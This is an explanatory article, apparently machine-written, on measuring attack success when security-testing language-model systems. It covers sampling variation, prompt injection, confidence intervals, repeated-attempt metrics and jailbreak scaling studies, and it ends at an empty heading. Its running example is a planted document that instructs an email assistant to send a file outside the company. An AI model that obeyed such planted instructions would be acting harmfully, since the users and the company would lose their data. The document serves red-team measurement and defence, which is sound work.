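# Security testing of language-model systems that vary from run to run: trials, success rates and reproducible records

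## Security tests on systems that vary from run to run

Security testing of a language-model system means attacking it to learn what a real attacker could make it do. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, one fragment at a time. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding tools and office assistants, many of which can also search files, run code, change records or send messages. Testers of these systems can repeat an attack exactly on an unchanged system and get a different result, which is much rarer with a web form or a database.

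Much of this testing concerns prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text the model reads. An indirect injection arrives in a document, an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the system itself. The strength of a reported success or failure as evidence depends on what causes the variation between runs and on exactly what the tester claims to have found.

### How a model picks the next token

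A model handles text as tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

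where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through this for a customer-support system with four possible next steps. They treat each step as a single token for simplicity.

| Next step | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
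|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, here the order lookup. Under sampling, it lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains the number. At a temperature of 1, any number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and any number from 0.981 upwards selects the denial. The denial therefore comes up about twice in a hundred draws, and someone who watched ten runs would probably not see it.

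Other sampling settings shorten the list of options before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given total. With top-p at 0.9, the denial drops out because the first three steps in the example reach 0.981. Repeating a test at that setting would not produce the denial at this step, though the same model would occasionally produce it when drawing from the full list.

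A sampled run can, in principle, be repeated exactly. The pseudo-random numbers come from an algorithm with a starting value, called the seed, and Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, input, software and numerical conditions generate the same tokens. Testers rarely control all these conditions outside the laboratory, and deployed systems can vary even at temperature zero.

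### From one token to a different action

The software adds each chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text, so one different token changes the probabilities for everything after it. In a chatbot, the result may be only a different phrase. An agent is a system in which the model's output triggers actions through software tools. It adds a second loop around the token-by-token loop, in which the software carries out the action given in the output and feeds the result back to the model.

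A small difference early in a run can change its outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on 500 programming tasks, ten times per setting, with two kinds of agent software and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one pair of runs, both at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. The wording diverged at token 94, and one run turned to searching for a particular piece of code while the other turned to checking the source code in general. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

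None of these runs involved an attacker, so they don't measure how often an injection succeeds, but they do show the mechanism at work in the kind of loop that an injection exploits. Not every changed token matters. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which studies the effect of replacing single tokens, started from the expectation that most of the likely alternatives change only the surface of a text, while a few change its outcome. Runs can also differ only in the details of an action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes pairs of runs that call the same tools in the same order but fill in different values. Those values may be what matters most to a security tester, since they include details such as the recipient of an email.

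Runs can also vary for reasons other than sampling. A search may return different documents, a web page may change overnight, or a slow service may time out and trigger a retry. Fixing the sampling seed does not prevent any of these. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such applications into three layers, from most to least predictable: an outer shell of ordinary code, a middle layer that assembles the text for the model, and the model itself. Conventional tests still work on the shell. For example, a check that blocks email to unapproved addresses can give the same result every time, whatever the model produces.

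### Database injection, prompt injection and attacks on timing

Security testers came to language models with habits formed on older flaws, especially SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box, and the database executes them. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2024) pointed out that a database is deterministic and a language model generally is not. A tester can so infer from a database's response to a probe whether the flaw exists. Selvi shows a prompt injection that fails on the first attempt but succeeds when the same input is repeated. In database testing, that first failure would have suggested that the application was protected.

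Selvi also warned of the opposite error, in which a tester mistakes a model's invention for a breach. A model may respond to an injection with a made-up list of its secret instructions, or with details of something that does not exist. Selvi advised repeating the same input, or slight variations of it, many times and then verifying each apparent success.

A more fundamental difference between SQL injection and prompt injection would remain even if language models were perfectly repeatable. Database programmers can use parameterised queries to separate commands from data, so that the database never treats a user's input as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025, that a language model has no such boundary. The model predicts the next token from all the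 text it is given, whether that text is a developer's instructions or a stranger's document. This makes prompt injection possible, and variation between runs can cause a tester to miss it.

Attacks that work only sometimes are older than language models, however. In July 2024 the maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access to computers, fixed a critical flaw involving a race condition, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two operations. Under laboratory conditions, the attack took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections. The Stack's *OpenSSH vulnerability CVE-2024-6387*, a technology news report, gives a figure of roughly 10,000 attempts. A tester who stopped after a hundred would very probably have missed the flaw. Operating system suppliers still shipped patches, and nobody required the attack to work every time before calling the flaw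 a vulnerability.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scoring system for software flaws, also accounts for attacks that don't work every time. Version 3.1, as the Eclipse Foundation explains it, rates an attack as less complex if its code works every time and as more complex if it needs, for example, many attempts to win a race condition. Language-model systems that sample their output vary as part of normal operation. In conventional software, as Ma and colleagues note, variation tends to come from concurrency or outside services, and engineers can usually control it.

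### The email assistant and the terms of a test

For example, a company might give its staff an email assistant that can search a shared folder, read documents and send messages with attachments. An employee asks it to summarize some documents, one of which was planted by an attacker. The planted document contains an instruction to send a certain file to an address outside the company. The attack succeeds if the assistant makes a tool call (a structured command to the mail software) that sends the file to that address.

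| Term | Meaning | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A fixed test situation: the system, the user's task, what the attacker controls, the attacker's goal and the rule for deciding success | The assistant, the request for a summary, the planted document, the file the attacker wants and the rule about the sending call |
| Trial | One complete run of a scenario from a clean starting state | One request, carried through to the assistant's last action, with mailbox and folder freshly restored |
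| Configuration | Everything fixed before a trial: model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, filters, sampling settings and surrounding software | One version of the model with its mail and search tools, at stated settings |
| Judge | The program, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded | A script that finds the sending call and checks recipient and attachment |
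| Transcript | The full ordered record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results | Everything from the employee's request to the final reply |
| Attack success rate | Successes divided by a stated denominator | Trials in which the assistant sent the file, divided by all trials |

Sources use different names for these terms. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a scenario a "task" and a judge a "grader", though its "trial" and "transcript" mean much the same as here. The guide also separates what an agent says from what it has done. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An email assistant therefore meets the success rule if it sends the file without saying so, but not if it only says it has sent it.

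Small changes to the success rule can change the number of successes recorded. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes 20 scenarios for an agent whose tools include email, web search and file deletion. Its judge records a success when the attacker's target text appears in the values of any action call. If that text were an email address, an agent that searched the web for the address would count as compromised, even if it had sent no message. The rule for the email assistant is narrower, so the two rules would score some transcripts differently.

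*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) treats any change of model, prompt or temperature as creating a new system under test. By that standard, if a supplier updates the model overnight, the next day's trials belong to a new series. A tester who rewords the planted document between attempts, as Selvi's advice allows, is likewise testing a new scenario. Rewording the document is a sensible way to look for flaws, but the pooled results no longer estimate the chance of success for any single attack.

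Attack success rate is the most easily misread term, because its denominator varies from study to study. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports the fraction of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action, and separately the fraction in which at least one of several attempts succeeds. Such figures can differ widely. If a tester runs ten scenarios ten times each and every scenario yields exactly one success, the attack succeeds in 10% of trials but at least once in 100% of scenarios.

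### Four claims, and what one success does for each

Suppose a tester has a single transcript in which the email assistant sends the file. The tester could be claiming that this failure can happen, that it happens at a particular rate, that this assistant is less safe than a competitor's, or that it is not safe enough to deploy.

One genuinely successful attack is enough to show that a system can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a critique of how researchers use attack success rates, acknowledge that red teaming (deliberate attack by a friendly party) often serves as an "existence proof", valuable for the examples it finds without any attempt to count them. If a supplier says that the assistant cannot be made to send files to strangers by instructions in a document, one transcript in which this happens refutes the claim, and a thousand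 later trials without a success would not restore it for that configuration.

A failure seen once may be rare, but it still matters because an attacker can plant a second document as easily as the first. The OpenSSH flaw was also rare per attempt. It is more important to confirm that the failure was genuine, meaning that the tool call really occurred, the attacker had only the access the scenario allows, and leftovers from an earlier trial did not cause the result. Once those points are confirmed, the tester does not need to reproduce the failure on demand.

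The same transcript gives little information about the success rate. Each scenario has an unknown per-trial success probability, the chance that one trial of it succeeds, and a single success rules out only a probability of zero. The true value could be 0.01% or nearly 100%. If the tester kept trying until something worked and published only the last attempt, readers cannot tell how many failures came before it. An estimate needs the number of trials as well as the number of successes, and an interval to show its uncertainty.

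Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims that a comparison of two systems' success rates might support. The first is a description that one rate in the study is higher than the other. The second is an inference that the difference would hold beyond the attacks tested. The third is an evaluation that one system is therefore safer, which also depends on whether the rates measure anything worth calling safety. They show how such conclusions can fail using a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreak methods, attacks meant to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The reported success rates were 89% for the first method and 31% for the second, but the first method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in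 392 responses.

A success against one assistant and a failure against its competitor is even weaker evidence, because two identical systems could easily produce that pair of results. In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though each run covered all 500 tasks.

Whether a system is safe enough to deploy depends partly on how much harm is acceptable, so a success rate alone cannot settle it. The company would also need to know what the assistant can reach, how often attackers could try, and what happens when an attack works. An assistant confined to published brochures and one with access to payroll files could have the same success rate, yet only the first might be acceptable to deploy. David C argues that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, and that a system whose security cannot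 tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. One successful attack can rule out deployment if the company's standard is that the file must never leave. If the standard allows some failures, the company needs to know the success rate and the likely damage.

A system that passes every security test may still be vulnerable. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, a post by a manager at a security firm, describes a chatbot that passed its team's attack tests but revealed its confidential instructions to a user two days after launch. The post names neither the team nor the product, so the story is at most an illustration. The user succeeded with a variation that was not in the test suite, so more trials of the existing attacks would have measured their success rates more precisely without testing that variation.

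## What one success, no successes and many trials can prove

Suppose a tester runs the email scenario 20 times and the assistant sends the file in six of them. The observed attack success rate is 30%, but the per-trial success probability, *p*, could be well above or below that. To find the plausible range for *p*, we need a model of how the trials produce their results, and the usual starting point is the binomial.

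### The binomial model

The binomial model has three conditions. The tester fixes the number of trials *n* in advance, every trial has the same *p*, and the result of one trial has no influence on another. The chance of exactly *x* successes is then

P(*x*) = C(*n*, *x*) · *p*ˣ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* of the *n* trials succeed. With *p* at 10% and 20 trials, two successes are the likeliest result. A series with no successes at all still has a 12% chance, so about one tester in eight would see an apparently secure system.

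Each condition can fail in practice. A model update or a rewording of the planted document can change *p* partway through the series. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, or the software returns a stored answer to a repeated request, the trials are no longer independent. A system that gives nearly the same output every time at temperature zero is a milder case, because 300 repeats of one request may provide little more information than the first.

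### An interval around an observed rate

The simplest 95% confidence interval takes the observed rate *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated as √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few trials, the interval can be far too narrow. For example, one success in one trial gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

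The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error from each candidate value of *p* instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every *p* for which

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² · *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For six successes in 20 trials, *z*²/*n* is 0.192. The interval's midpoint is 0.332 and its half-width is 0.187, so the interval runs from 15% to 52%. The table also gives the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial probabilities.

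| Successes | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 19% to 81% |
| 6 of 20 | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% | 12% to 54% |
| 60 of 200 | 24% to 36% | 24% to 37% | 24% to 37% |

A single success is weak evidence against a *p* of 20%, even though Wilson's lower limit is 21%, because one trial in five would succeed at that rate. Wilson's method is an approximation and is least reliable with one trial; the exact lower limit is 2.5%. Both limits hold only if the tester planned one trial of one scenario and reported it whatever happened.

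Some bug bounty programmes set a 50% threshold for an attack's reliability. Five successes in ten trials are also weak evidence of whether an attack meets that threshold, because the interval runs from about 25% to about 75%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the intervals on simulated evaluations with a known true rate. They generated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results and counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. Even with 100 results, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as stated, even in small data sets, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for success-or-failure data.

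The margin of error a tester can accept depends on the size of the rate. A margin of one percentage point is precise for a rate of 30% but nearly useless for a rate of 0.5%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) therefore sets the margin relative to the rate. By the usual approximation, estimating a rate to within half its value takes about 140 trials if the rate is 10% and about 1,500 if it is 1%.

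### When no trial succeeds

Zero successes in *n* trials have the probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants an upper limit on *p* can look for the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 20 clean trials the bound is about 14%, and after 300 it is about 1%. A tester needs 59 clean trials to get the bound below 5% and nearly 3,000 to get it below 0.1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, 3/*n* approximates the bound well once *n* is above 30 or so. A stricter tester can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound after 20 clean trials to 21%.

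Medical researchers know the shortcut as the rule of three and use it when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, adds two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they observe and for how long? The first question matters as much in security testing. If the success rule for the email assistant covers only the final reply, 300 trials recorded as clean may include some in which the file leaked.

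The bound also applies only to the planted document that the tester repeated. If the tester draws 300 different documents at random from a larger collection and tries each once, the same 1% bound applies to the average success rate across the collection, but individual documents in it may still succeed every time.

An upper bound that is low for a single trial can be high over repeated attempts. If the attack failed in all *n* trials, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in *k* further attempts is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*). With 20 failed trials and five further attempts, this bound is 53%. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester did, the bound is 95%, whatever *n* is. A test series without a success is therefore reassuring only if it has many more trials than the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

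### Attackers who can try again

The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 5%, 25 attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used that number of attempts in one test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) caution that the formula may not fit attacks that adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. Each extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to record a false success.

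If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*ᵏ. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

The choice between these measures depends on how many chances the attacker gets. The single-trial probability *p* fits an attacker who gets one chance, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the security team. Success within *k* attempts fits an attacker who can retry easily and needs only one success. The email assistant's attacker can retry this way, since every employee who asks for a summary of the shared folder starts another attempt with no further work by the attacker.

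Success on all *k* attempts suits an attacker whose plan fails if any attempt fails, such as one who must capture every instalment of a weekly report. It also suits an engineer deciding whether an attack is reliable enough to use as a routine test after each software change. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes it for grading jailbreaks, because a high value at large *k* shows that an attack works reliably. It would be badly misleading as a measure of a system's security. When *p* is 50%, ten attempts all succeed only 0.1% of the time, but at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time.

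A tester who has *n* trials of a scenario, *s* of them successful, can estimate success within *k* attempts without knowing *p*, as long as *k* is no larger than *n*. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain a success:

1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard unbiased estimator. It gives 87% for six successes in 20 trials and *k* = 5. Putting the observed 30% success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ instead gives 83%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

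### Why an average rate is not enough

A test usually covers many scenarios, and an average over them hides how the successes are spread. If every scenario has a *p* of 10%, one attempt at each breaks 10% of them on average, and ten attempts at each break 65%. If instead one scenario in ten breaks on every attempt and the other nine never break, one attempt at each still breaks 10%, but so do ten attempts or a thousand. A report giving only the 10% average would be the same for both systems, although an attacker who keeps trying would do far better against the first.

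Real systems lie somewhere in between. The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, is a convenient way to describe them. With parameters α and β, its density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(α − 1) · (1 − *p*)^(β − 1), and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is small, many scenarios have success probabilities close to zero.

All four sets of scenarios below have the same average rate.

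| Spread of *p* across scenarios | Broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario at 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Beta with α = 1, β = 9 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| Beta with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| One in ten always, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Reporting both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success gives readers some idea of the spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for Shade, an automated attacker that searches for ways past the model's defences. In cyber misuse, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection, individual attempts only rarely succeeded, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios. For biological and chemical requests, it succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. Shade explores many unproductive paths by design,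 so its success rate per attempt partly reflects how it searches and cannot validly be used as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) came much closer to all-or-nothing results, although nobody was attacking it. It attempted each of 128 programming tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. Very few individual tasks therefore had a success rate close to the overall rate of just under 20%.

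### Predicting success after many attempts

Testing every scenario a thousand times is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer trials. If the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the share of scenarios still unbroken after *k* attempts has an exact formula, in which Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions:

[Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + *k*)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + *k*)]

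For large *k*, the share of scenarios still unbroken after *k* attempts is close to a constant times *k*^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derived the same power law. Ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many scenarios unbroken if α is 1, and about half as many if α is 0.3.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method called SABER, for predicting how often jailbreaks succeed. The tester makes *n* attempts at each harmful request and counts the successes. A fitting procedure then finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. It treats each count as a noisy result of *n* trials, so a request with no successes in ten trials does not enter the calculation as one with a *p* of exactly zero. The version that usually did best starts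 from the share of requests broken after *n* attempts, *A*ₙ, and extends it to a larger number *N*:

*A*_N = 1 − (1 − *A*ₙ) · (*n*/*N*)^α

If 80% of requests broke within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share within 1,000 attempts is 92%.

To check such predictions, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, for each of 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simple calculation, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, had an average error of 12.04 points because it treats every request with no successes so far as unbreakable. SABER did worst on the attack that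 randomly alters a request's spelling and capitals, used against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges. It predicted 83% and the simple calculation gave 67%, while the true figure was 89%.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take about 466 attempts in one combination (the true number was 484), 382 in another (320) and 197 in a third (223). The same experiments showed that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations were less successful than a trained attack model on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

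These are good predictions, but they depend on assumptions that a security tester should check. Attempts at the same request must be independent and have the same probability of success. Kazdan and colleagues, who use a similar Beta model, say that this rules out jailbreaks that adapt to earlier responses. The success probabilities must also fit a Beta distribution, which they did acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues tested. Each fit applies to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so changing any of these requires a new fit. The experiments covered text-only requests to two fairly small models, not agents with tools. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates of the risk.

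The most important assumption concerns scenarios with *p* close to zero, because these stay unbroken after many attempts. A Beta distribution always includes some scenarios with *p* arbitrarily close to zero, but none at exactly zero. If a filter makes some scenarios unbreakable, the curve should level off below 100%. Feng and colleagues extend the formula for that case by adding a parameter for the unbreakable share.

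*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a strong attack has at least some minimum chance of succeeding on even the safest request. The share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts then shrinks roughly as *k*^(−ν) · e^(−μ*k*), where ν and μ are constants fitted to the data, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. If the minimum is 5%, for instance, each further attempt breaks, on average, at least a twentieth of the remaining requests. Halder and colleagues saw clear departures from the power law in a small Llama model under attack, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to it.

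These cases are hard to distinguish with a small test. If a scenario has no successes in 100 trials, its *p* could be zero or nearly 3%. Over 1,000 attempts, a *p* of zero gives no chance of success, while nearly 3% makes at least one success almost certain. Experiments directly support SABER's tenfold extrapolation for jailbreaks, but a prediction for a million attempts would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

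### Repeats of one scenario say little about the others

Variation between scenarios also affects how uncertain the average is. Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios 20 times each and counts 60 successes in the 200 trials. The Wilson interval for 60 of 200 is 24% to 37%, but it treats each trial as independent evidence about attacks of this kind. If the tester happened to choose two scenarios in which the system was unusually vulnerable, their 40 trials would raise the average, and running each scenario another 20 times would not correct for that choice.

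Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of an average over *S* scenarios with *m* trials each as

σ_b²/*S* + σ_w²/(*S* · *m*)

where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the variance between trials of the same scenario. More trials per scenario reduce only the second term. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios: σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). Dividing the formula above by the variance for fully independent trials leaves

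1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. The number of trials divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. With 200 trials in groups of 20 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the trials are worth about 69 independent ones. Survey statisticians have long put the effective size into Wilson's formula, as *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* explains. For the 30% success rate, the interval widens to between 20% and 42%.

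A ρ of 0.1 may be optimistic. Under the Beta model, ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1), which is 0.09 for the set with α = 1 and β = 9 but 0.5 for the set with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for AI agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, mostly with 64 trials per question. They found values between 0.30 and 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. At those values, the tester's 200 trials would be worth between 13 and 30 independent ones. GAIA involves no attacker, so published values of ρ for attack scenarios would be a better guide. A tester who runs several trials per scenario can also estimate ρ from the results.

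### Performance on the tested items and on similar ones

Whether clustering makes an interval wider or narrower depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the items that could have been in it. For a security test, benchmark accuracy would be the success rate against these 50 planted documents, and generalized accuracy would be the rate against documents of the same kind.

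Only a claim about similar tasks has to allow for chance in which tasks were chosen. In the coding results from *Contain, Conform, Compare*, one session had 512 runs, four for each of 128 tasks. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, which is too large for a claim about repeating the same tasks and too small for a claim about similar ones. Most tasks turned out the same way every time, so variation within tasks was only 34% of the total. The standard error for repeating the same 128 tasks is therefore 1.01 points. The 34% share also implies a ρ of about 0.66, which raises the standard error for a claim about similar tasks to about 3 points.

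Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are the sum of an overall level for the system and an adjustment for each item. The model treats the adjustments as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width along with the overall level. The fitted model can then provide estimates of the generalized rate, the difficulty of each item and the split between the two kinds of variance.

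The NIST team tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks of non-security questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, mixed models and plain averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not in generalized accuracy. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of tasks, one about simple tables and the other about the validity of logical statements. Splitting the variance showed that their results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run but varied more from one question to another. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, especially the bell curve, which would fit poorly if most scenarios never fail and a few always do.

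No such method can make up for items that the tester never sampled. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks of AI agents, in which the same model often ran inside different agent software. Rankings of complete systems were reliable, scoring 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the model scores by less than 0.10, because the uncertainty came from trying each model in only two or three kinds of software. Likewise, testing one email assistant with a thousand documents can show a good deal about that assistant but rather little about the same model in another product.

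Generalized accuracy describes items drawn at random, but in security, unlike in ordinary benchmarks, an attacker picks whichever attack works best. The most vulnerable scenario may therefore matter more than the average, but the highest observed rate is likely to overstate the true one. If 50 scenarios each have a true success rate of 10% and get ten trials, the chance that at least one shows four or more successes is nearly 50%. Before reporting the worst scenario, a tester should run it again and estimate its rate from the new trials alone.

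### How many scenarios, how many trials, and when to stop

To test a claim about a single scenario, such as whether a fix has closed a known flaw, the tester should run every trial on that scenario. The tester can use the zero-success bound to choose how many trials to run. If no attack succeeds, 59 trials support a claim that *p* is below 5%, and 299 support a claim that it is below 1%.

To estimate an average over similar attacks, it is better to spread a fixed number of trials over more scenarios. In the variance formula from Mustahsan and colleagues, this reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. At a ρ of 0.1, 200 trials are equivalent to 69 independent ones if they are divided among ten scenarios, 143 if divided among 40, and the full 200 if each scenario gets one trial. However, running only one trial per scenario gives no information about variation within a scenario.

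New scenarios also cost more than repeats, since someone has to write them and check the success rule. If setting one up costs *c* times as much as running a trial, the most economical number of trials per scenario is about

√( *c* · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

When *c* is 25, that is 15 trials if ρ is 0.1 and five if ρ is 0.5. Using very few scenarios is best avoided in any case, because Bowyer and colleagues found that with small samples, even intervals adjusted for clustering contained the true value too rarely.

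Predictions about persistent attackers need more repeats, though fewer than one might expect. Feng and colleagues compared ways of dividing roughly the same number of attempts among requests, and got smaller errors from 80 requests with ten attempts each than from 159 with five or 40 with 20. With ten times as many attempts in total, using all 159 requests was slightly better than using fewer. Kazdan and colleagues use earlier results to choose the scenario for each new trial, concentrating on those with the fewest successes. The Beta fit remains valid under this rule because it accounts for the number of trials in each scenario. A plain average of all the trials would be invalid because the hardest scenarios would dominate it.

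Stopping at the first success causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester repeats a scenario until the attack works, at trial *t*, and reports a rate of 1/*t*. Averaged over many such tests, the reported rate is

−*p* · ln(*p*)/(1 − *p*)

This comes to 26% for a true *p* of 10% and 4.7% for a true *p* of 1%. Lucky early successes produce very high reported rates, such as 100% or 50%, and the rates from long series cannot be far enough below the true rate to balance them.

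Pooling the scenarios can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose half the scenarios have a *p* of 50% and half have a *p* of 5%, for an average of 27.5%. If the tester stops each scenario at its first success, the vulnerable ones take two trials on average and the resistant ones take 20, so total successes divided by total trials is about 9%. A reader who knows only that the tester stopped early cannot tell whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

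Stopping after the first success doesn't affect the measure of success within *k* attempts, since a scenario that has already broken counts as broken whatever happens next. It saves money but loses information about how often the attack works. To get an unbiased rate, the tester can treat the early success as proof that the attack can work, then run a new series of trials with a length fixed in advance.

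Stopping when the attacks happen to fail is just as misleading. A supplier who repeats a 20-trial check until one batch comes back clean will need about eight batches, on average, to pass a system with a *p* of 10%. The last batch alone would suggest an upper bound of 14%, while all the batches together would give a fairly good estimate of the true rate.

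## Experiments that repeat the same attack

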